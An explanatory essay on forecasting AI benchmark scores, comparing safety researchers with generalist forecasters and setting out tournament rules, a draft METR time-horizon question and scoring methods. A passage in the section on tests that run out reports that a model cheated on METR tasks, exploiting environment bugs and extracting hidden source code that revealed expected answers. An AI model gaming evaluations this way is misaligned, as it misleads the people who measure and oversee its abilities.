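# AI safety researchers and generalist forecasters: who has predicted AI benchmarks better, and what that shows

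## The groups being compared and the tests they forecast

Since 2021, several research groups have run contests in which people predict how artificial intelligence (AI) systems will score on specific tests, usually one to three years ahead. The entrants include machine-learning researchers, economists, policy analysts and experienced forecasters with no special knowledge of computing. Many of the target dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with the actual scores.

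AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and many of them think that very capable systems could arrive soon and go badly wrong. Superforecasters, who earned that name through accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, have on average been less worried. In one 2022 tournament, experts in various fields put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1% (interview by Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The contests bear on this longer argument about risk because they may help show whether safety researchers or superforecasters have a record that earns more trust when they disagree about AI.

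Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a partial solution, which is to find out who is accurate over short periods and then see what those people believe about the long run. Forecasts of AI test scores are the obvious place to start. But the experts behind the 6% figure were not all AI safety researchers, or even all AI experts, which is much of why the question is hard to answer.

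### What a benchmark is, and who sets the top score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs from real software projects. The system edits the code, and automated tests check whether the repair works. Cybench has 40 tasks from computer-security competitions. The fastest human team on each task took between two minutes and 25 hours.

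The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. But on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, the code the system starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

Forecasters mostly predict the state of the art, the best credible score any system has reached by a given date. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) defined it for his questions as the highest accuracy "credibly claimed" for any machine-learning system by the closing day. The figure depends on what people have run and published, as well as on what systems could do. Steinhardt notes that several known methods could raise MMLU scores, but nobody had formally documented the gains on that benchmark, so they did not affect the answer.

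The word "credibly" gives organisers considerable discretion, as a survey on AI progress in 2025 shows. Late in 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, who ran the survey, refused to count this score in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) because it came from the best of five attempts at each task, and a human engineer normally has no access to the hidden tests that identify the best attempt. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later analysis of the same survey, nonetheless lists 71.7% as the score after o3. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

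Test conditions can also affect whether a score counts toward a forecast. After Steinhardt published his results, readers argued over a MATH score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Some said the score could not count because the contests behind the problems forbid calculators, while another reader found nothing in the question's wording to exclude it. The tasks in a benchmark sometimes change too. Epoch AI reports that the maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, changed most of its tasks in a single update in July 2025.

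These disputes are minor compared with the main problem with most predictions about AI, which is that they have no agreed test. Two people who disagree about whether "AI will transform office work by 2030" can both claim success in 2030. On a benchmark question, forecasters predict a number for a set date, the evidence is public, and feedback comes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve belief, and benchmark questions supply some. It also notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and further progress no longer shows.

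Epoch AI warns that a high RE-Bench score does not imply that AI systems can automate AI research at a company with millions of lines of code. Unlike that research, RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and involve few things to do at once.

### One forecast, from question to resolution

In a hypothetical example, an organiser asks in January what the highest score on a 500-task software benchmark will be by 31 December. The rules allow one attempt per task and no access to the hidden tests. The current record is 60%.

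A forecaster looks at how fast the score has risen, considers which companies are likely to release new systems, and submits three numbers: 70%, 78% and 86%. These are quartiles. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be below 70%, an even chance that it will be below 78%, and a three-in-four chance that it will be below 86%. (Murphy and colleagues typically collect forecasts of continuous quantities in this form.)

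In August a company announces 90%, but it kept the best of five attempts, so the organiser rejects the claim. In November a university group publishes 83% on single attempts. Another company posts 88% on 3 January, three days after the deadline, so the organiser settles the question at 83%, a step called resolution.

The forecaster guessed somewhat low, but the result, 83%, was between the outer two numbers. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the result into a number for comparing entrants. A single score is weak evidence of skill. If the second company had published a week earlier, the answer would have been 88%, and a different entrant might have scored best. The timing can be this close in real contests. The record MATH score for the first round of a contest that Steinhardt's group opened in 2021 appeared on the day the question closed.

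### Superforecasters, experts and safety researchers

Murphy and colleagues define a superforecaster as someone who qualified in one of two ways. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others built a highly accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose parent company adds its best performers to the pool. Earlier research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, but on questions about geopolitics. Their skill may not carry over to AI, and the benchmark contests can test whether it does.

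Many writers use "superforecaster" more loosely. Steinhardt uses it for any generalist with a strong record, including the paid forecasters on Hypermind, the commercial platform that hosted his group's contest. "Generalist forecaster" is the safer name for a practised forecaster without specialist knowledge, whether or not that person met the formal rule for superforecasters.

Domain experts are people the organisers invite for their knowledge of the subject, and their backgrounds can be quite different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 recruited experts in several fields that bear on human survival, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the same institute began in 2025, all the experts have some tie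 to AI, but they can be, for example, economists who study automation. The 339 experts in the first three rounds comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

AI safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, through technical means or policy. No tournament rank or citation count defines the group, and people on its edges disagree about who belongs.

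The terms "concerned" and "sceptical" refer to forecasters' beliefs about AI risk, not their jobs. People who are worried about AI can still qualify as superforecasters, and AI experts aren't necessarily worried. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris about a project that brought together 22 people from the two ends of the range. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%.

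People seldom fit into just one of these groups. Eli Lifland has a record as a generalist forecaster and published his own predictions for the questions in the 2021 contest. He is also a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, progress surges and grave dangers follow. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, called him a superforecaster, but Lifland declined the title in a reply that was evidently his. He later helped to run the survey on 2025. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the next edition, the organisers said they had registered their own forecasts for 2025 and would do so again. Lifland could defensibly be counted as either a generalist or a safety researcher, and in a small study the choice could change the result.

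Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, counts himself among machine-learning researchers, and his group built the MATH benchmark. He also teaches forecasting, commissioned the 2021 contest and, from July 2022, registered his own predictions. He is a domain expert, but he is unusually practiced at stating probabilities, so his results are a poor guide to how an ordinary machine-learning researcher would do.

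The contests also share entrants. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT told Steinhardt in a comment that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some apparent expertise in this field may be early access to results, and not everyone with that access will abstain.

### Three stand-ins for "AI safety researcher"

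None of the main studies compares the accuracy of AI safety researchers, as a separate group, with that of generalists on the same questions. The studies instead group people by domain expertise, by timelines (when they expect AI to match humans at most or all work) or by how much risk they say AI poses. Each grouping is a proxy for whether someone is a safety researcher or a generalist, and each misclassifies some people.

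| Study | Forecasts collected | Participants | Stand-in | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest | August to September 2021 | Paid forecasters; Steinhardt separately from July 2022 | Domain expertise, in the person of one researcher | Steinhardt |
| XPT | June to October 2022 | 169 domain experts and superforecasters | Domain expertise | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Concerned and sceptical groups | Before September 2024 | 22 people | Stated risk | Rodriguez and Harris |
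| AI Digest survey | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | 421 respondents | Timelines; stated risk | Binksmith and colleagues |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in the first three rounds | Domain expertise | Murphy and colleagues |

Organisers can check domain expertise against publications and jobs, but it is a weak stand-in for work on AI safety, since a computer scientist who thinks the danger is nonsense counts the same as one who has spent a career on it. LEAP comes closest to a finer label. Murphy and colleagues tagged people with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with directing resources to where they do most good, and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Readers cannot use the tag to pick out the safety researchers, because it also covers people who work on other global catastrophes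 and anyone whose employer once had funding from the movement. Murphy and colleagues call it deliberately over-inclusive and used it to reweight the answers. It applied to 14% of the people they invited and 28% of those who responded.

Timelines are easy to ask about, but short ones are common both among people who work on AI safety and among people who are building AI and are eager for it. Sorting people by timelines would put a company founder who expects human-level AI in 2029 and welcomes it in the short-timelines group, and leave out a worried researcher who expects it in 2045. Timelines also don't translate directly into predictions about benchmarks. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with Lifland to different views of how closely benchmark scores track progress towards human-level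 AI. Two people who disagree about that could forecast the same score and draw opposite conclusions from it.

The AI Digest survey is also limited by who responded. Its organisers recruited mainly through the social network X and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. So about four-fifths of the "long" group expected it in the 2030s, which most people would call soon. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expects such machines by 2040 and fears the consequences, a combination it calls fairly common in the AI safety community. The sample is therefore a loose proxy for that community, though a relatively inexperienced one. 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

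Stated risk is closest to what people are arguing about, and it can separate people whom timelines would group together. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the 22-person project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, though they may have disagreed about which decade. Yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 250.

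Grouping people by the risk they state ignores their occupation. A worried novelist counts as concerned, while a safety researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 1%, but thinks reducing it is worth a career, may not. Who counts as concerned also depends on the cut-off. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, so someone at 5% would be among the least worried quarter of that sample. Yet 5% is fifty times the figure given by the sceptics in Karger's project.

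## Designing a forecasting tournament on AI benchmarks

An organiser comparing safety researchers with generalists has to make most of the important decisions before the first forecast comes in: the rules, the questions, whom to invite and what to put on the entry form. Contests since 2021 have had problems with all of these, and a single line in the rules can change the official answer by ten points or more.

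### Which scores count

The argument over whether a MATH score could include help from computer code arose because entrants could easily miss the rule. One of the benchmark's creators had ruled out calculators early in 2022, but did so in a comment beneath a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

Allowing code and forbidding it are both defensible. In some of the contests behind MATH, every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a short program can try all the candidates. A high score obtained that way is weak evidence of mathematical reasoning. The people who supplied the human scores for comparison also worked without calculators. But people who use AI systems usually have code available, and a score without it may understate what the systems can do in practice. The same benchmark builder accepted calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them. A forecasting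 contest should state its choice in the question itself. The disputed 84.3% came too late to affect the answer for June 2023, but questions about later years were still open.

Rules on training data can matter as much. The paper that set the MATH record for June 2023 also described a method that would have added about ten points, but the method used training data that Steinhardt's rules did not allow, so the lower score counted.

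The organiser also has to decide whose measurements to accept. OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the highest score that Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI points out that entrants in the AI Digest survey on 2025 saw a starting figure from OpenAI's test, but the final answer came from Epoch AI's own test. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Some of that accuracy may be luck, because people who thought they were predicting a rise of about 15 points were predicting a rise of about 21 from Epoch AI's score for o3.

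Independent measurements are usually the better choice. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported. They also recount that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta's entry on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, was a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the one it released. A good rule therefore also limits the question to systems the public can use.

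Relying on outside testers limits coverage, because they are slow and skip many models. The 2025 answer for RE-Bench came from a single model on five of the seven tasks. Accepting developers' figures would provide more scores, but entrants would then have to guess what companies will choose to publish. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the respondents' median forecast was 20 points too low. As a compromise, the organiser could name an independent tester and accept a developer's figure only if the tester has published nothing by a set date.

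Even when the same tester runs the same model, the score can depend on the harness, which is the software that passes tasks to the model, manages its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that an independent tester built, and 95% with one that includes the developer's own features for managing long contexts. If the forecasting question doesn't name a harness, forecasters who predicted 62% and 93% can both claim to have been right.

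The higher score a company gets with its own special software may be closer to what a determined customer could get out of the model. But the standard harness seems preferable for a forecasting tournament, because entrants can study it in advance and would struggle to predict what software a company will write.

### When the test changes or runs out

A tournament organiser can use one fixed version of a benchmark or switch to new versions as the maintainers revise it. A fixed version keeps scores comparable, but testers may stop running it. Switching ensures a supply of new scores, but those scores may no longer measure what entrants were asked to predict.

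The 2025 question on OSWorld was about a benchmark that kept changing. After the big revision of July 2025, the maintainers changed another 10% of the task instructions, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change without the maintainers doing anything. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the official answer as 66.3% and later as 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

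Corrections cause the same difficulty, even when everyone agrees that they improve the test. Suppose the maintainers of a mathematics benchmark remove seven of its 50 problems because they are faulty. A system that had solved 30 of the original 50 had a score of 60%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score rises to about 70% with no gain in ability. A forecasting question that opened before the correction needs a rule for which score counts, and "the highest score on the benchmark" doesn't provide one.

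Some tests run out of hard tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, reports AI ability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about two hours has a 50% horizon of about two hours.

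In June 2026 METR (2026) published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It also believes a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

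The spread is so wide partly because the suite has few very long tasks. Five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). Once METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks. The problem also occurs without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability.

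When an AI system exceeds the range a test can measure, the tournament should give partial credit rather than cancel the question. If the tester can establish only that the system is above some level, entrants should still gain or lose points based on whether they expected it to get that far. Canceling would be unfair to entrants who expected fast progress, because it would remove the questions on which they were most right.

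Fixed maximum scores are easier to handle, as long as entrants know about them. The highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, based on the individual task limits that the AI Digest organisers had listed. Some respondents still forecast a higher score, and Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit. Organisers could show the maximum on the entry form and ask anyone who exceeds it for a reason.

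### Choosing a fair mix of questions

Suppose every question in a tournament is about the top score on a benchmark where scores have been rising quickly. Someone who predicts a twenty-point gain on every benchmark may beat a forecaster who has thought carefully about each one if progress is fast that year, but would do badly on every question if progress is slow. Either way, the organiser learns only about one opinion on the pace of progress and the year's luck, even if the results table lists five questions.

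The benchmark half of the AI Digest survey consisted of five tests related to AI research. Epoch AI notes that scores on two of them, FrontierMath and OSWorld, move closely with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. Forecasting errors may be less correlated than scores, but the five questions probably provide less evidence about forecasters' skill than five independent questions would.

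Steinhardt's 2021 contest covered MATH, MMLU, a test of video understanding, and a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10 with pictures altered slightly to fool the system. This last benchmark tests robustness, meaning reliable performance under deliberate attack. By June 2022, progress on robustness had been somewhat slower than the forecasters expected, while progress on the other three had been faster. The robustness question was useful because an entrant who always bet on fast progress would have done badly on it.

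A tournament should also include questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The AI Digest survey had one question on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies and another on the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. For public concern, the median was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Benchmark questions alone could not have shown that the same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

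A tournament could also include questions about AI adoption. LEAP has questions on the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, and on the share of ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles. Most of its target dates are 2030 or later, but an organiser could ask about the same quantities a year or two ahead.

These measures also need careful definitions. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the year's actual revenue. Of 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two the full-year total. Epoch AI could not tell which the other 22 meant. The poll figure depends on which months one averages.

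Finally, some questions should be about things that most informed people expect not to happen. Four of the AI Digest questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for one of its models' dangerous abilities. Three resolved "yes", and the fourth, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. A forecaster who gave every increase a high probability would have done well without being able to tell likely increases from unlikely ones.

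Questions that will probably resolve "no" are especially useful for comparing safety researchers with generalists. If worried people tend to expect harm too soon, only questions about harm can reveal it. An organiser could ask whether an AI-related accident will kill more than a stated number of people within two years, or whether more than 5% of Americans will name technology as the top national problem in a poll. A few AI Digest respondents forecast figures above 5%. If generalists dismiss unlikely events too readily, one or two surprises would count heavily against them. The list therefore has to be long enough that a single surprise does not decide the contest.

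### Recruiting people and keeping the comparison fair

People who volunteer to forecast AI are self-selected, whatever their profession. Steinhardt suspected that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, which would partly explain why experts did better in 2023 than he had expected from talking to colleagues. He attributed some of the rest to effort, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and had a little money at stake.

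An organiser can reduce self-selection by drawing names at random from a list, such as the staff of AI safety organisations or the authors at a machine-learning conference, and reporting how many accept. Paying everyone to complete the same set of questions also helps. In the AI Digest survey, 380 people answered the RE-Bench question, but only 317 answered the one on revenue. If those who stopped differed from those who continued, comparing results on the two questions means comparing different groups. Randomising the order of the questions would at least spread the missing answers evenly across them.

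Steinhardt's contest offered $5,000 per question, spread over four yearly deadlines, with larger sums for the later ones. Paying more for distant dates makes sense because people otherwise have to wait years for a small reward. A single prize for first place would be a mistake because second place would pay no more than last, which would tempt entrants to submit extreme forecasts. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for work that included a forecast of MATH in 2026.

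To compare groups, the organiser also has to record each forecaster's group before the results are known. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% in January, sees a year of surprising progress and says 20% in December. If the organiser asks only in December, they will put her in the concerned group after her score has been decided. The organiser also has to set the cut-offs between groups early, or they could try several and report the one that gives the most striking result.

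The organisers could also use the entry form to ask whether, over the past year, the person spent at least half of their paid working time on preventing severe harm from AI. The answers would identify safety researchers far better than timelines or stated risk, the stand-ins that existing studies rely on, although some people at the edge of the field would dispute the cut-off. The organisers should still collect timelines and stated risk separately so that the three can be compared.

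#### Information dates

In summer 2022, Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July, and Hypermind stopped taking forecasts on 14 August. The XPT had one stage before Steinhardt's date and one after. These differences mattered because a new Google model had raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% around the start of July, so an early entrant who had missed the news faced a different task from a late one who had read it.

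The AI Digest survey had the same problem within a single contest. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. A group that happened to answer early would look pessimistic largely because of when it answered, rather than because of its members' judgement.

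Even people who answer on the same day can start from bad information. The revenue question gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. An entrant who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the first figure and $19.2 billion from the second. Both forecasts would have been far too low, but the organisers' baseline would have accounted for about $5 billion of the first one's error.

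The simplest solution is to give everyone the same dated summary of current scores and a short window, perhaps two weeks, to submit forecasts. Forecasts should also expire. One reader asked Steinhardt whether the Hypermind results for 2023 included old forecasts that nobody had updated since the previous year. If so, the results would partly reflect who had logged in to update their forecasts.

#### Insiders

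One participant skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score early, which led to a small argument among Steinhardt's readers. One reader replied that inside information is good for a prediction market because it makes the forecast more accurate. Another objected that people who know a company's secrets have a duty to the company, and that a bet can reveal a secret just as a leak can.

Another reason to keep insiders apart in a contest of forecasting ability is that someone who has already seen a result isn't predicting it. But banning employees of AI companies would go too far, since many safety researchers work at them and most employees don't see every result. Relying on insiders to abstain would reward those who dishonestly enter anyway, and would remove some of the best-informed experts from the expert average. The organiser could instead require entrants to declare any unpublished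 scores they have seen, then publish results with and without the forecasts of those who declared any.

### Getting people to state what they believe

An organiser can tell how uncertain forecasters were only by collecting a full probability distribution from each of them, or at least several points on it. If two people forecast a benchmark score of 60% and the result is 80%, their errors are the same size. But one may have been nearly certain that the score would fall between 55% and 65%, while the other thought anything from 30% to 90% was plausible. The second person judged the uncertainty better, and a single number from each would not show this.

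Full distributions take longer to give and can put off people without training in statistics. The AI Digest organisers asked for a single number and let respondents add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench, 149 of 380 people gave a valid range, and 87% of those ranges contained the result. On revenue, 58% of 111 ranges did. These numbers are useful, but they cover only the minority who chose to add a range. Making the range compulsory and asking for fewer forecasts would probably have been a better use of people's time.

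The design of the form can also distort what people submit. On some questions, Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain some of the narrow forecasts. Lifland wondered in his notes at the time why the maximum was so low. He later thought there was about a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% range for MMLU in 2022 would have contained the result. On MATH, the biggest miss, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

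He would also have liked to combine several curves, as Metaculus allows. This is particularly helpful for a little-used benchmark, where the record may hardly move because nobody trains a system for it, or may jump because a company makes a serious attempt. A forecaster who expects one or the other needs a distribution with two peaks, but a single bell-shaped curve puts most of the probability between them.

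The participant who skipped MMLU recalled that Hypermind plotted current scores beside the question, and suspected that this drew uninformed forecasters towards numbers that were too low. A tournament could easily test this guess by showing the chart to a random half of the entrants. Leaving the chart out would make the contest partly a test of who can look up the latest record. Showing it seems better on balance, since it at least gives every group the same starting point.

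A question's wording can mislead readers of the results as well as entrants. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match to reality in December 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

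Readers found two faults with that. First, the best match among three descriptions may still be a poor match, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in the rapid scenario had happened. Second, an expected share of votes is not a probability. Imagine a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. This panellist would correctly answer LEAP's question with 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance. Someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism, but rewording cannot recover the panellists' probabilities because they never gave them.

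### Questions that won't settle in time

LEAP used a future vote because "rapid progress" has no official measurement. Other questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, have a clear answer that will come too late. Reciprocal scoring can reward careful thought about these questions now. The organiser divides entrants into groups that cannot communicate, asks each person to predict another group's median forecast, and pays more for closer predictions. If the other group's median is 8%, a person who predicted 7% earns more than one who predicted 20%.

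Asking entrants to predict the other group's median is meant to make them weigh the evidence carefully, because they expect the other group to do so. This can fail if everyone settles on the conventional figure. A safety researcher who believes the risk is 25% but expects superforecasters to say 1% scores best by answering 1%, however good her reasons for 25% are. The organiser therefore needs to ask separately for her own belief, as the XPT did in 2022.

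In the dispute over AI risk, reciprocal scores mainly show how well each side understands the other, which leaves open who is right. An organiser could make the scores more informative by scoring forecasters the same way on benchmark questions, then checking whether the people who best predicted other forecasters also best predicted the benchmarks.

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with a running record of each entrant's accuracy. They model these on the tournament IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which showed that organisers can identify people and methods that consistently beat simple baselines. They also want standard question formats, because changing the wording of questions about advanced AI has shifted median answers by decades.

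The range of dates seems about right for benchmarks. Over less than six months, the result may depend mostly on which company releases a model before the deadline. After more than two years, the benchmark may well have saturated. The proposal is weakest in moving from milestones to longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want to weight long-run opinions by short-run accuracy, but they call the method for doing so an open problem. They list machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets as forecaster types, so a tournament with only those labels would leave out safety researchers as a group.

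### A complete question on METR's 80% time horizon

METR's measurements suit a forecasting tournament because METR is independent of the developers and the measurements follow a published method. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives each model's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which the model should succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR measures how long humans take over each task and runs each model on it about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

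$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*k*. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *k* equal to 1, the 80% horizon is three hours. If *k* is 0.5, it is only 45 minutes.

The 80% horizon is therefore shorter and will take longer to exceed the range where METR has plenty of tasks, which is why it is used here. However, it depends heavily on *k*, so a few faulty tasks that no system can pass could lower it considerably.

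The suite is also changing. METR published an update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should extend the suite's range, but the open-ended ones may make scoring less certain. The draft below uses the new suite and has a fallback.

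| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published by noon UTC on 31 January 2028 for an eligible model? |
| Eligible models | Any member of the public in the United States can use the model, free or for payment, by 31 December 2027. Versions that a company has tuned for the test do not count. |
| Task suite | The suite in METR's update of 20 November 2026. If METR has published no 80% values on it by 1 February 2027, Time Horizon 1.1, the previous suite, replaces it. |
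| Starting figure | The highest 80% value that METR has published on that suite by noon UTC on 1 February 2027. Call it *S*. Every entrant receives *S* and a saved copy of METR's page. |
| Forecast | Five probabilities, that the result will exceed *S*, 2*S*, 4*S*, 8*S* and 16*S*. None may be higher than the one before it. |
| Dates | Entries open on 1 February and close on 14 February 2027. If METR publishes a higher value in that time, the organiser discards all entries, updates *S* and starts a new two-week window. |
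| Tester | METR only, with the harness behind its headline figure. A company's right to review METR's text does not disqualify a result. |
| Cheating | METR's standard method applies, so cheating attempts count as failures. |
| Doubtful or out-of-range values | If METR gives only a lower bound, the organiser uses that bound. If METR calls a value unreliable, the organiser uses the lower end of its 95% interval. Levels below this figure settle as "yes", and the organiser cancels those above it. |
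| Change of suite | If METR moves to a new suite, the organiser takes the highest-scoring model with values on both, divides its new value by its old one, and multiplies all five levels by the answer. If no model has both, only values on the old suite count. |
| Missing results | If METR publishes neither a value nor a lower bound for any model released after 30 June 2027, the organiser cancels the question. |
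| Corrections | The organiser uses METR's figures as they stand at the deadline and ignores later changes. |
| Entrants' background | Before forecasting, entrants state their occupation, the share of their paid work that concerns preventing severe harm from AI, their timelines, and their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. |
| Inside information | Entrants declare any unpublished scores they have seen. The organiser reports group results with and without them. |
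| Payment | $100 for a complete entry with written reasons, and up to $100 more according to accuracy. |
| Judges | Two people with no entry in the contest, whom the organiser names on 1 February 2027. They publish a decision with reasons by 14 February 2028, and a third person, also named at the start, settles any disagreement. |

The multiples of *S* come from a disagreement about the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, 11 months of progress would take the record to about 3*S* on the slower trend and 6.7*S* on the faster one, with the 4*S* level between them.

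Several of the less obvious rules respond to METR's past practice. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models on the old suite, so an organiser cannot count on a particular model to link one suite to the next. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, so a new model may not receive a time horizon. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary on Opus 5.5. If the organiser rejected results because the developer had such control over the text, the question might go unanswered.

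Suppose *S* is three hours, so the five levels are 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours. If METR's highest value at the deadline is ten hours, the first two settle as "yes" and the other three as "no". If METR instead publishes a value of 30 hours for its best model, but calls the value unreliable and gives an interval that starts at 14 hours, the first three settle as "yes" and the organiser cancels the other two. An entrant who gave a high probability to 12 hours gets credit for it, but one who also expected more than 24 hours gets no extra credit, so the rule still puts the boldest forecasters at a disadvantage.

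## Scoring forecasts and comparing groups

Entrants who answer the draft question on METR's time horizons can earn up to $100 extra for accuracy, so the organiser needs a formula for scoring their probabilities against the result. Several good formulas exist, and two of them can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders. Comparing groups requires further choices, such as how to combine the members' forecasts and how much weight to give a win on a few questions.

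### Scores for yes-or-no questions

Suppose an organiser awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who said 80% would get 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.2 for a "no". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show that this rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who honestly gives a six a 17% chance averages 0.72 points per roll, while one who says 5% averages 0.80 and one who says 0% averages 0.83.

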